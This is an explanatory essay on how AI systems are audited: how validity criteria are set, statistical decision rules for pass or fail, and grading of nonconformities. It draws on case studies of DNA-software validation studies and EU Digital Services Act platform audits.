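These steps give the auditor a criterion: "The system flags at least 90% of life-threatening calls, on calls like those the service receives." Given the provider's definitions of a life-threatening call and of the sample, another auditor could repeat the test. But other auditors starting from the same word might have arrived at different criteria.

| | Criterion | What "valid" means here | What it leaves out |
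|---|---|---|---|
| A | The system flags at least 90% of life-threatening calls, on calls like those the service receives. | The software recognises danger. | False alarms, and differences between groups of callers |
| B | For adults, for children and for callers whose first language isn't English, the system flags at least 85% of life-threatening calls and at most 20% of the others. | The software recognises danger whoever is calling, without overwhelming dispatchers. | Whether dispatchers act on the flags |
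| C | In a three-month trial, ambulances reach life-threatening cases sooner with the system than without it. | The software improves the service. | Delays to other patients, and rare failures that a short trial won't reveal |

All three are defensible, but they can lead to different verdicts on the same software. Software that flags 92% of life-threatening calls overall but only 70% of those from callers whose first language isn't English passes A and fails B. Software that produces so many false alarms that dispatchers ignore it may pass A and fail C. Software that flags 88% fails A, but it may pass C if dispatchers recognised fewer emergencies without it.

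The auditors disagreed about which properties "valid" includes before they tested anything, so they may all have tested correctly. Criterion A is the easiest to apply but the weakest, since software that flags every call would pass it. C is closest to the reason for buying the software, but it requires the service to use the software on real patients before anyone has approved it. A committee might reasonably require B before launch and C afterwards. If the committee requires only validity, whoever writes the criterion makes that choice.

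### Published attempts to fill the gap

Several documents aim to guide providers or auditors through these steps. The table compares the Fraunhofer catalogue, a set of requirements for robustness audits from October 2026, and the opening clauses of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the standard on quality management for AI providers. iTeh Standards hosts a public sample of the draft, and the final version may differ.

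| Step | Poretschkin and colleagues | Owotogbe and colleagues | Draft of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Provider describes it and names unsuitable uses | Audit states it and names unsuitable uses | Provider defines it |
| Properties | Catalogue lists them, provider selects by risk | Robustness only, audit names the disturbances | AI Act supplies the broad headings |
| Measure | Catalogue suggests some, provider chooses and justifies | Standard measure where one exists | Provider chooses a standard or its own solution |
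| Acceptable level | Provider sets and justifies it | Audit states it and adapts it to the field | Provider sets measurable objectives |
| Sample | Provider sets a target for coverage | Must cover the people and conditions in the claim | Provider sets a strategy for managing data |

None of the three supplies a pass mark. They differ mainly in how much reasoning they demand from whoever sets one.

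The Fraunhofer catalogue is the most thorough. Its method derives objectives from risks and criteria from objectives, then builds from the evidence up to a judgment on the whole system. For robustness, the provider estimates how often each disturbance will occur and how strong it will be, then defines a boundary within which the system must still work. For the ambulance software, this could be a certain ratio of speech to background noise. The provider sets a target for each disturbance within the boundary. Beyond the boundary, the software should detect that it can't process the call.

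The final step of the method is less exact, because a missed criterion doesn't automatically mean failure. The assessor may accept gaps that are within reasonable limits and that the provider could not avoid because of a trade-off. Two assessors could therefore reach different verdicts from the same measurements. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) calls the catalogue the most comprehensive guideline of its kind but also says it is hard to use. A developer looking for everything the catalogue recommends about data has to search all six of its dimensions.

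Owotogbe and colleagues cover only robustness. Their central idea is that an audit should test a specific claim that names the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. For example, "the ambulance software is robust" would become "the software flags at least 85% of life-threatening calls when traffic noise reaches a stated level". If the software passes, the auditor has evidence about traffic noise but not about dropped connections or unfamiliar accents. Making claims this specific would improve most audits, including those unrelated to robustness.

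They drew 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and comments from two respondents led to a 44th requirement, on components from outside suppliers. The survey offers only modest support for the requirements, because just 8% of the people invited responded and about four in five respondents had at most three years' experience of assessing or auditing robustness. It is also much easier to agree that an audit should state an acceptance criterion than to agree on the criterion. Nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits, so it is unknown whether they would lead two auditors to more similar conclusions.

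One requirement is that practitioners should receive practical guidance on selecting tests and thresholds, which someone else would have to write. Several respondents wanted common measures and terms but warned against forcing the same tools and methods on every field. The same tension led Poretschkin and colleagues to leave out thresholds.

The opening clauses of the EN 18286 draft leave the most decisions to the provider. The provider identifies which legal requirements apply, decides which AI systems its quality management covers, and chooses a strategy for complying. To show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, it can follow harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. The draft gives the example of a fall detector company that develops its own solution from a detailed risk assessment. The provider also sets its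 own quality objectives, which must be measurable.

The draft states that the Act's essential requirements support conformity assessment even without harmonised standards. This seems optimistic, because the draft defines an essential requirement as one that names results or hazards without specifying technical solutions. A provider of the ambulance software would still have to choose among A, B and C.

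### When nobody has agreed on a measure

Auditors who have no agreed measure usually check procedure instead. They ask whether the provider set a criterion, tested the system against it and acted on the result. For the ambulance software, the auditor would look for a document that sets the 90% target, a test report and, if the software missed the target, a record of what the provider did about it.

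Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article by auditors for auditors, recommends testing a system's behaviour directly as well as checking the processes around it. But when it applies the criterion of fairness to a fictional loan system, it asks the auditor to evaluate how the system "defines and measures fairness" and how it deals with bias. It gives no level of unfairness at which the system would fail. It tells auditors to adapt criteria using professional judgment and acknowledges that this may make audits inconsistent. To address this, it suggests using recognised frameworks, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, and being open about how the auditor chose the criteria. Openness would help readers compare audits. The frameworks would help less, because two auditors who both follow them could still disagree about whether 85% or 90% is enough.

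Auditors have good reasons to check procedure. An auditor with no medical training shouldn't overrule emergency doctors about acceptable risk. Two auditors are also more likely to agree on whether a target exists than on what it should be. And a provider that sets targets and tests against them will probably notice some failures that a careless one would miss. *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Mock, Schmitz and colleagues, 2021), a study sponsored by Microsoft, examined an early draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It concluded that a certified management system helps establish that an AI system is trustworthy but isn't sufficient, and that more detailed technical requirements and tests are also needed.

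A procedural check does not measure how well the system works. Suppose one provider sets a target of flagging 60% of life-threatening calls and its software flags 63%, while another sets a target of 95% and reaches 93%. Only the first provider has met its criterion, and if the second does nothing about the shortfall, the auditor may record a nonconformity. Yet the first provider's software misses 37 of every hundred life-threatening calls, and the second's misses seven. An ambulance service that sees only the verdicts would choose the worse product, and the second provider would have a reason to set a lower target next time.

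The auditor may also fail to notice that a measure lacks construct validity. If the provider had counted how often the software agreed with the dispatchers' original codes, it could have kept complete records and set an ambitious target while the software repeated the dispatchers' mistakes. Checking that the provider followed its own criterion also gives callers no say in what that criterion should be, even though they bear the risk of a missed emergency.

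An auditor can do better than this without choosing the target. The EN 18286 draft defines verification as confirming that a system meets specified requirements, and validation as verification where those requirements are also adequate for the intended purpose. So an auditor who confirms that the first provider's software reached 60% has verified it but not validated it. To validate it, the auditor would also need evidence that 60% is adequate, such as a comparison with unaided dispatchers or the opinion of emergency doctors who don't work for the provider. If the provider has no such evidence, the auditor can refuse to call the software valid. If it does, the certificate could state the criterion and the result, so that an ambulance service could decide for itself whether they are good enough.

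## Deciding pass or fail on the evidence

Suppose the ambulance service and its auditor have chosen criterion A, which requires the software to flag at least 90% of life-threatening calls. In a test on 200 such calls, it flags 186, or 93%. Another 200 calls would probably have given a slightly different figure. To allow for this, the auditor calculates a 95% confidence interval, using a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. The interval for this test runs from about 88.6% to 95.8%. The true rate could be above or below the 90% threshold, so the auditor needs a rule for deciding whether the software passes.

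### Simple acceptance and guard bands

Laboratories that test weights and voltmeters have the same problem. Their main guide is JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology reprints in full in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The guide defines a decision rule as a documented rule for taking measurement uncertainty into account when accepting or rejecting an item.

Under simple acceptance, the auditor compares the measured value with the threshold, so the software passes because 93% is above 90%. When the measured value is at the threshold, the verdict has about a 50% chance of being wrong. Laboratories therefore normally use this rule only when the uncertainty is below an agreed maximum. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the British accreditation body, calls a decision "worthless" if nobody has considered uncertainty at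 any stage. If the ambulance service wanted an interval of no more than two percentage points either side, the provider would need to test more than 600 life-threatening calls.

A guard band is a safety margin between the threshold and the result an item needs to pass. Laboratories often make it twice as wide as the standard uncertainty of the measurement. The chance of wrongly accepting an item is then at most 2.3%, if the errors follow a normal distribution. For the ambulance software, an auditor can get similar protection by requiring the whole confidence interval to be above 90%. The software would then have to flag at least 189 of 200 test calls (94.5%), so it fails with 186. It would also fail with a narrower margin that allowed a 5% risk of wrong acceptance.

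In JCGM 106, the consumer's risk is the chance of passing an item that should fail, and the producer's risk is the chance of failing one that should pass. For the ambulance software, the callers bear the consumer's risk. The table shows how two products would perform in a test on 200 life-threatening calls.

| True rate | Correct verdict | Chance of passing under simple acceptance | Chance of passing with the guard band |
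|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Fail | 23% | 0.2% |
| 93% | Pass | 96% | 25% |

The guard band almost eliminates the risk that the worse product passes, but the better product now fails three times out of four. With 400 test calls instead of 200, the better product would pass about 55% of the time, and a measured rate of 93% would be just enough to pass. The ambulance service would need about ten weeks, rather than five, to receive that many life-threatening calls.

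An assessor can also put the margin on the other side of the threshold, so that an item fails only when the evidence against it is strong. JCGM 106 calls this guarded rejection and gives the example of speeding. If a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h should issue tickets only at about 107 km/h or above. Under guarded rejection, the ambulance software would fail only if its whole interval were below 90%.

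The guide treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of error. Guarded rejection seems right for a fine or the withdrawal of a certificate, because an authority should be sure before it punishes anyone. A guard band seems right before launch if a failed test would only delay a sale, because a missed emergency could kill someone. But if dispatchers working alone recognise 85% of life-threatening calls and the software flags 93%, delaying it also harms callers. Whoever chooses the rule therefore needs to know what the service will do if the software fails the test.

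### Who chooses the rule

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to agree on the decision rule with its customer and name it in the report, unless the specification already contains one. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the international association of laboratory accreditation bodies, calls for this agreement before the measurements start, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one. A provider that chose simple acceptance after seeing the 186 would be deciding for itself whether it passed.

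The AI Act has no decision rule for accuracy. It doesn't specify how much of the range of possible values must lie above the threshold, or whether every relevant subgroup must clear it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) raises both questions. UKAS notes that many published standards also lack a decision rule, and tells laboratories and customers to add one in their contract. This helps little when a provider assesses itself under internal control, because no customer has to agree to the rule.

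The term "guard band" can also refer to different safeguards. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) applies JCGM 106 to a system for underground navigation and rescue. One criterion limits how often the system chooses a class that was absent when the researchers measured again. A system guessing at random would do this 55.8% of the time, so the researchers set the ceiling at half of that, 27.9%. They call the difference a guard band, although they did not derive it from measurement uncertainty. Another criterion requires even the system's weaker runs to beat chance by a set factor, and the researchers acknowledge that it has no guard band.

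### The probability that a pass is wrong

Before a test, the auditor can calculate how likely a product with a given true rate is to pass. After the test, it is more useful to know the probability that software that flagged 186 of 200 calls has a true rate below 90%. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2024) extends the guide to proportions estimated from a sample, such as the share of faulty items in a batch, and shows that the probability also depends on what the assessor knew before the test.

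An auditor who considered every true rate equally likely before the test would put the probability at about 9%. Another auditor might have seen similar products perform worse. If that experience counted as much as another 100 calls, with 88 flagged, the probability would be about 25%. Both auditors would be reasoning correctly from the same test. Göb and colleagues want this prior knowledge to come from past samples or, if there are too few, from a careful survey of experts. Auditors of a new kind of AI may have to rely on the experts.

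These calculations account only for chance variation in the sample. JCGM 106 assumes that the assessor has already corrected for known systematic errors. If the test recordings were clearer than real calls, or the doctors had misjudged which calls were life-threatening, the true rate could be far outside the interval, and testing more calls collected and judged the same way wouldn't reveal the error.

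### A group with only 20 calls

Of the 200 life-threatening calls, 20 came from people whose first language isn't English. The software flagged 17 of these, or 85%, with an interval of about 64% to 95%. If each group had to reach 90%, the software would fail under simple acceptance and pass under guarded rejection. If the threshold for each group were 85%, as in criterion B, it would pass under simple acceptance, but one more missed call would have made it fail. With a guard band that required the whole interval to be above the threshold, it could not have passed at either 85% or 90%, because even if it had flagged all 20 calls, the interval would have started at about 84%.

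The auditor doesn't have enough evidence about this group, and a good decision rule should allow for that result. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on AI that detects objects with laser scanners, uses three outcomes. A performance target is "applicable" in some condition of use if the whole interval meets the limit, "not applicable" if the whole interval misses it, and "not determined" if the limit falls inside the interval. According to the paper, an undetermined result can hide a breach of the limit.

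One of UKAS's examples includes a "retest" outcome for results near the limit. ILAC instead describes a "conditional pass" and a "conditional fail" for results within a guard band's width of the threshold. "Not determined" seems a better label, because a buyer could easily read "conditional pass" as "pass".

If the group's true rate is 85%, the provider would need about 140 life-threatening calls from the group to show that the rate is below 90%. The ambulance service receives that many in about eight months. Meanwhile, someone must decide whether dispatchers may use the software for these callers. The service could have a person check each of their calls while the provider collects more data, which is safer than treating an inconclusive result as a pass.

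### Documents, interviews, observation and records

Much of the evidence in a management-system audit isn't numerical. Suppose the software company's procedure requires an engineer from outside the development team to approve every release. The auditor reads the procedure, asks engineers how they approve a release, watches them do it and inspects the approval records for some past releases.

The procedure shows only what the company intends. An engineer may describe the official process instead of the one the team actually follows, and may be more careful when an auditor is in the room. Records cover the months when no auditor was present, but someone could have filled them in later. The auditor therefore learns most by comparing these kinds of evidence. If the engineers describe a step that never appears in the records, the auditor should find out why.

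A sample of records can also miss problems. Suppose the company made 60 releases in a year, six of them without approval. An auditor who picks 12 releases at random will miss all six about a quarter of the time. If the company chooses the 12, the auditor learns even less.

Some laboratory tests also rely on human judgment. In UKAS's example of a smell test, the laboratory may report a result only if it has prepared the sample correctly, kept it at the right temperature and used an examiner who scores at least 99.5% in a daily proficiency test. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to evaluate their auditors' competence, but it sets no comparable score for an auditor who judges whether a risk assessment is adequate.

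### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, or how sure an auditor needs to be. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, defines both by the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when something is materially wrong.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and then gives an opinion, such as "the company complied, in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and states only whether they found anything that suggests a material problem. In the release example, an auditor seeking limited assurance might read the procedure and interview two engineers. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also watch a release and inspect a good sample of records.

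Neither level of assurance is set as a percentage. "Acceptably low" states an outcome but not a method, so two auditors can both promise reasonable assurance and do different amounts of work. The definition of risk also excludes the chance of wrongly failing a company that complied.

The standard also requires the evidence to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. If staff had filled in 60 approval forms the night before the audit, the auditor would have plenty of evidence but could not trust it.

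### Nonconformities and repairs

Certifiers of management systems grade their findings instead. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One unapproved release among the 12 would probably be minor, while five would probably be major. Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can also add up to a major one, because they suggest the whole process is failing.

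The company must make a correction, which repairs the immediate fault, and take corrective action, which removes the cause. For the unapproved release, the correction could be a late review by an independent engineer. The corrective action could be changing the release tool so that nobody can publish software without approval.

Before it grants a certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has dealt with every major nonconformity. For a minor one, it only needs to accept the company's plan to fix it. If it can't verify the repair of a major nonconformity within six months of the stage-two audit, it must repeat that audit before recommending certification.

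A company that fails a requirement therefore usually fixes the problem instead of being refused a certificate. It has already paid for the audit and has a list of what to fix, and once it has fixed everything, the certification body has no reason to refuse. This is sensible, because a management system exists partly to find and correct faults. But a customer who sees the certificate can't tell whether the auditor found no major problems or a dozen, and the company may not yet have fixed the minor ones.

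A company that gives up halfway may never receive a formal refusal, so the share of applicants who get a certificate isn't a pass rate. To judge how strict a certification body is, a customer would need to know how many applicants dropped out, how many had major nonconformities, and how often the body later suspended or withdrew certificates.

Letting a provider repair its software and try again is riskier when the evidence is a test score. Software with a true rate of 88% has a 23% chance of passing under simple acceptance. If the provider took the test three times with new calls each time, without improving the software, the chance of at least one pass would be 54%. If the provider reused the same 200 calls, it could adjust the software to those calls without making it better at recognising others. An auditor who allows a retest should therefore require new calls and count the earlier failures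 as evidence.

### Fixed rules for grading

Auditors use judgment to decide whether a failure is major or minor. In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) try to make this grading explicit for ISO/IEC 42001 audits of AI that controls physical equipment, such as robots. They divide the standard's main clauses into 159 questions. For each question, an assessor records how fully the organisation meets the requirement, whether any failure is systemic or repeated, how serious its physical effects could be and whether it concerns safety or security.

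A program then goes through 26 rules in order and applies the first one that fits. The result for each requirement is conformity, an opportunity for improvement, a minor nonconformity, a major nonconformity or "not assessed". The rules do not determine whether the organisation gets a certificate.

Surve and colleagues tried the method on an invented robot company, for which they wrote a full set of documents and records. Some documents listed controls as implemented although the records contained no sign of them. The program found 143 conformities, one opportunity for improvement, eight minor nonconformities and seven major ones. That is 90% conformity, but under ISO/IEC 17021-1 any one of the seven major nonconformities would delay the certificate. The example triggered only nine of the 26 rules, so it shows little about how well the other 17 work.

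They also applied the method to public records of the October 2023 accident in San Francisco, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The records were enough to assess only 51 questions, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities, which is unsurprising because accident reports focus on failures. The other 108 questions were marked "not assessed", so missing evidence counted as neither a pass nor a fail.

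The program always gives the same grade for the same inputs. Surve and colleagues warn that independent assessors may still disagree, because the assessors supply those inputs. Suppose two assessors find the same unapproved release. One records it as an isolated mistake, while the other notices that the release tool lets anyone skip the approval and records a systemic failure. The program could correctly grade the first record minor and the second major.

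Fixed rules are still useful, because the two assessors could compare their records and see exactly where they differed. But they couldn't determine from the rules who was right. The 159 questions also depend on judgment, because a single analyst derived them from the standard and another might have divided it differently.

### From many findings to one verdict

An auditor with dozens of findings needs a rule for combining them. In audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, a negative conclusion on any one requirement makes the overall opinion negative. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, an audit of the social network X for August 2024 to June 2025, shows this rule in practice.

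BDO set out to give reasonable assurance on 75 requirements. It reached a "positive" or "positive with comments" conclusion on 51. For another 14, the situation they cover had not arisen during the period, so BDO checked only how X had designed its processes. The remaining ten were under formal investigation by the European Commission, and BDO concluded it could not test them properly. It gave a negative overall opinion, but wrote that without those ten it would have been "positive with comments".

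BDO therefore gave a negative verdict because evidence was missing, not because it had established a breach of the ten requirements. None of the three permitted opinions means "not determined". The previous year's audit, published as X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), left out obligations for which there was too little evidence. How an auditor treats missing evidence can affect the verdict as much as the evidence itself. BDO also cautions that different acceptable benchmarks can give materially different results, and X was responsible for developing its own benchmarks where it needed them.

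Requiring every item to pass can also fail good products when the evidence is statistical. If an auditor checks 20 properties, each with an independent 4% chance of a wrong fail, a product that deserves to pass them all has a more than 50% chance of failing at least one. The chance of at least one wrong pass also grows with the number of properties checked. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* recommends dividing the permitted error by the number of results that a safety argument relies on. This widens each interval, so the provider has to collect more data.

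Some assessors average a system's scores, which lets strengths offset weaknesses. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, study a score that combines accuracy, explainability and robustness. In a simplified version, a system that scored 0.95 for accuracy, 0.90 for explainability and 0.55 for robustness would average 0.80 and pass a threshold of 0.75. It would fail if its lowest score had to meet that threshold.

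When all three measures come from the same test data, their errors tend to be correlated, and the interval around their average also needs to account for this. In simulations, Sokolov and colleagues found that 95% intervals that ignored the correlation could contain the true score only 80% of the time.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* adds that a combined metric makes it harder for outsiders to see which errors the provider considered acceptable. Separate thresholds make this easier to see, but someone must still decide how strict each should be.

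For the ambulance software, a minimum for each group of callers seems essential, because good results for other callers don't help someone whose stroke the software misses. In this test, the software could have flagged only 11 of the 20 calls from people whose first language isn't English and still reached exactly 90% overall.

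## Audits that satisfy the wording but not the purpose

A software auditor can find something to match each requirement and still leave readers of the report not knowing whether the system does its job. Similarly, if a building code requires a fire extinguisher on every floor and a landlord keeps each one in a locked cupboard, an inspector who checks only the wording will pass the building, although nobody could reach an extinguisher in a fire.

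Researchers can study whether audits serve a standard's purpose only where the reports are public. Two public collections are detailed enough: American crime laboratories' studies of software that analyses DNA, and the yearly audits that large online platforms must publish under EU law. The standard in the laboratories' field is so loosely worded that weak studies can comply with it. The EU law's wording is more demanding, but many auditors used the platforms' own definitions for terms the law leaves open.

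### Software that analyses DNA

A swab from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how well a suspect's DNA fits such a mixture and reports the result as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the mixture as if an unknown person did. A ratio below 1 means that the evidence is more probable if the unknown person contributed.

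Before using the software in real cases, a laboratory must run it on samples from known contributors. This internal validation study should establish which kinds of sample the software can handle. Since 2020, such studies have had their own standard, ASB 018, from the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences.

Judges rely on both the studies and the standards. In one federal case, the court treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the software's results. In two others, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated.

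*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined how much assurance compliance with ASB 018 gives. It used the five reports available in a public repository, which were written between 2016 and 2024 and total more than 280 pages. Two came from New York City and the others from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. All five concerned STRmix, one of the two leading products.

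The researchers listed every action that ASB 018 says a laboratory "shall" take. They then searched each report for any passage that could count as taking that action, and chose the most permissive reading whenever the wording was ambiguous. For example, the standard requires "sufficient" studies to deal with variation in DNA testing, and they accepted any test on at least two samples that captured one source of variation. On this reading, all five reports complied.

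Next, they worked out the standard's goals from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and compared the laboratories' work with these goals at five stages of an audit. The reports fell short of these goals at every stage.

| Stage | Goal | What the reports contain |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two laboratories gave the software information that an analyst would have to estimate in a real case |
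| Criteria | Set acceptable performance in advance | Results described as "high" or "expected", often with no figure to compare them with |
| Testing | Measure performance on varied samples | Accuracy tests on one-person samples only, although simple two-person mixtures were also suitable |
| Judgment | Name the kinds of sample that the software can't handle | No such limits, even after the software had made errors |
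| Reporting | Let outsiders check and repeat the study | Samples described as "varying", often without the ranges or exact results |

The problem with scope is the easiest to see. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can greatly change the likelihood ratio. In New York's 2021 study, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of the 40 five-person samples. Several of the software's false negatives, which wrongly suggested that a person had not contributed, occurred in such samples.

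Maryland and Palm Beach gave the software the true number instead. Their error rates therefore describe how the software performs when that number is correct, and the rates in real cases could be higher.

New York's report also claimed that a trained analyst would notice when certain results looked wrong and run the software again. This may be true, but the laboratory didn't test whether its analysts noticed.

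The number of samples also varied widely. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures and New York tested 40, and neither explained why its number was enough. If software mishandled one such mixture in ten, it would handle all 17 correctly about one time in six, and all 40 only about one time in 70.

In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of people who had not contributed to a sample and missed up to 16% of those who had. Maryland concluded that the software had performed "as expected". The laboratory had never stated what error rates it would accept, so it is unclear what result would have counted as a failure.

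### Why weak studies could comply

Jin and colleagues trace these shortcomings to the drafting of ASB 018, which leaves some important terms undefined. The standard describes validation as a way to determine the software's "limitations". The factsheet explains that these are limits on the kinds of DNA profile the software can analyse, but the standard doesn't, and it doesn't require a laboratory to record any limitations. Its definition of validation also mentions "predetermined specifications", but it doesn't require anyone to set them.

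Many of the verbs are weak too. A laboratory must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of getting the number of contributors wrong. A laboratory that enters a wrong number for one sample and notes that the likelihood ratio fell has considered the effect, but it still doesn't know how often such a mistake would implicate an innocent person or clear a guilty one. Palm Beach addressed precision, the variation between repeated runs, partly by referring to its earlier study of an older version.

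The third fault is that ASB 018 treats connected matters as separate requirements. One clause covers accuracy, another covers the analyst's inputs, and a third covers damaged samples. A laboratory can satisfy them with three unrelated experiments, measuring accuracy on easy samples in one, changing an input without measuring accuracy in another, and including a damaged sample in the third. A court needs to know how accurate the software is on damaged samples when an analyst supplies the inputs, but no clause requires a laboratory to test this.

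AI standards could easily repeat this mistake. The provider of the ambulance software described earlier could meet a clause on accuracy by testing it on clear recordings, and a clause on background noise with a test that never counts missed emergencies. The software would then meet both clauses, but nobody would know how many emergencies it misses when the caller is beside a road.

Finally, the standard requires test samples to represent the range that the laboratory intends to analyse, but it doesn't require the laboratory to state that range, and none of the five did. The researchers therefore had nothing to compare the samples with, and they accepted general claims that the software was fit for its purpose.

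### How much the permissive reading matters

The most permissive reading shows the least that a laboratory could do and still claim compliance. An accreditor might demand much more than two samples before calling a study "sufficient". Under the permissive reading, as the researchers describe it, any laboratory that carried out a study and wrote it up would pass five of the 16 requirements.

ASB 018 also cannot have caused most of the weaknesses, because three of the reports are older than the standard and New York's 2021 report doesn't mention it. Only Maryland claimed to comply. The study is better evidence for the narrower claim that the laboratories could have claimed compliance without changing what they already did. The standard advises laboratories to review past studies and add to them where necessary, but none of the three with older reports uploaded a revised version after 2020.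 They may have done this work privately.

The sample is small and may be unrepresentative. Jin and colleagues found five of the estimated 100 or so such reports, and these share much of their language, partly because laboratories used a template from STRmix's developers. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses about this kind of software, so they know it unusually well but also have a professional stake in the criticism.

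The loosest reading of a standard still matters in court, because a judge who learns only that a study "complies with ASB 018" can't tell how strictly someone interpreted the standard.

A stricter standard could still let laboratories set their own error rates. It could require each laboratory to state which samples it intends to analyse and what error rates it will accept, measure those rates using its own analysts' estimates, and stop using the software on samples where it exceeds them. Jin and colleagues recommend that drafters ask what is the least anyone could do to satisfy each clause. On the most permissive reading, anyone could satisfy the AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy by choosing a figure and calling it appropriate.

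### Open terms in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), under which BDO audited X, has special rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay an independent auditor to assess its compliance every year. The Commission added ChatGPT to the search engines covered by these rules in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). DSA audits are therefore a close comparison for AI audits, except that they assess services already in use, while a notified body under the AI Act would assess a system before its launch.

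Some of the vaguest duties concern recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone. Under Article 27, a platform must explain the "main parameters" of these systems in "plain and intelligible language", including why some count for more than others. If it offers several versions, it must let users switch between them through a "directly and easily accessible" setting. Article 38 requires at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling, which broadly means using personal data to predict what someone will like.

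The duties on risk are broader still. Article 34 requires a platform to assess "systemic risks" from its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce those risks with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

*From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared how platforms defined the terms on recommender systems for the first round of audits, published in late 2024.

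| Term in the Act | Definitions used in the audits |
|---|---|
| "Main parameters" | TikTok: broad categories of signals. Snapchat: the primary factors that determine the output. YouTube: no definition. |
| "Plain and intelligible language" | Pinterest: no acronyms or complex technical terms. TikTok: writing for a general audience with varying technical skill. |
| "Directly and easily accessible" | Facebook: intuitive, reliable and easy-to-find entry points. Snapchat: available to all users. Pinterest: shown at first in a pop-up and reachable with one click. |

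A setting five menus deep could satisfy Snapchat's definition of "directly and easily accessible", as long as every user had it, but would fail Pinterest's. Two platforms can therefore both pass their audits for this duty even if one makes the setting much harder to find.

### When auditors adopted the platform's benchmark

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the world's largest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round under the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, EY set its criteria for Facebook by copying the text of the Act and adding "management's definition" of an unclear term where Meta, Facebook's owner, had supplied one.

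Meta defines a "timely" response to a complaint as one made within 72 hours. It considers a user to post illegal content "frequently" after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case where EY said that any of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

Borrowing a figure from the platform can be acceptable. An auditor can check whether Meta met its 72-hour limit, and once the report is public, anyone can argue that 72 hours is too long. Borrowing a platform's definition does more harm when it leaves out the hardest part of the duty.

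*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its comparison of the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Act forbids a platform to show profiling-based advertisements to users it knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For Facebook and Instagram, EY took reasonable certainty to mean the age the user had given, so a 13-year-old who enters a false date of birth counts as an adult in the audit.

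Meta passed because it showed no advertisements to users it had identified as minors. Meta's definition is easy to check and doesn't require the company to collect more data about children. But the audit can't measure how many children see targeted advertisements, which is what the rule is meant to prevent. For YouTube, EY wrote that the platform separated minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but didn't give a figure or say how it had checked.

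The auditors also used different tests for the same duty. To check YouTube's recommendation settings, EY changed them and compared the recommendations before and after. For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the settings existed and were easy to reach. KPMG, auditing TikTok, said it could not get enough evidence to determine whether the settings had worked throughout the period.

Solarova and colleagues noticed that the auditor who admitted such limits reached less favourable conclusions, while claims without supporting figures passed. Four reports from two firms are too few to establish a pattern. But if the pattern holds more widely, an auditor who wants a satisfied client has a reason to reveal less about its tests.

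The clearest example involves Article 38, where Facebook and Instagram may have satisfied the wording but not the purpose. They offered recommendations without profiling, but campaigners complained that the choice was "non-sticky", meaning that it didn't last. Users who have to keep making the same choice have little control in practice. Holznagel notes that EY didn't raise the problem, and thinks this is because EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

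### When auditors declined to judge

EY gave no conclusion about Facebook's compliance with 14 provisions because the Commission was investigating it. KPMG did the same for TikTok on six provisions. Both sets included the main duties to assess and reduce risk. EY reasoned that the Commission might have important evidence EY had not seen.

Holznagel replies that the Act contains no exception for duties under investigation, and that an independent assessment is especially useful in such cases. FTI Consulting, X's auditor in the first round, did assess X's risk duties during an investigation. It reported seeing no evidence that X had carried out its risk assessments in a "robust and effective way". X hired a different auditor for the second round (DSA Observatory, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025).

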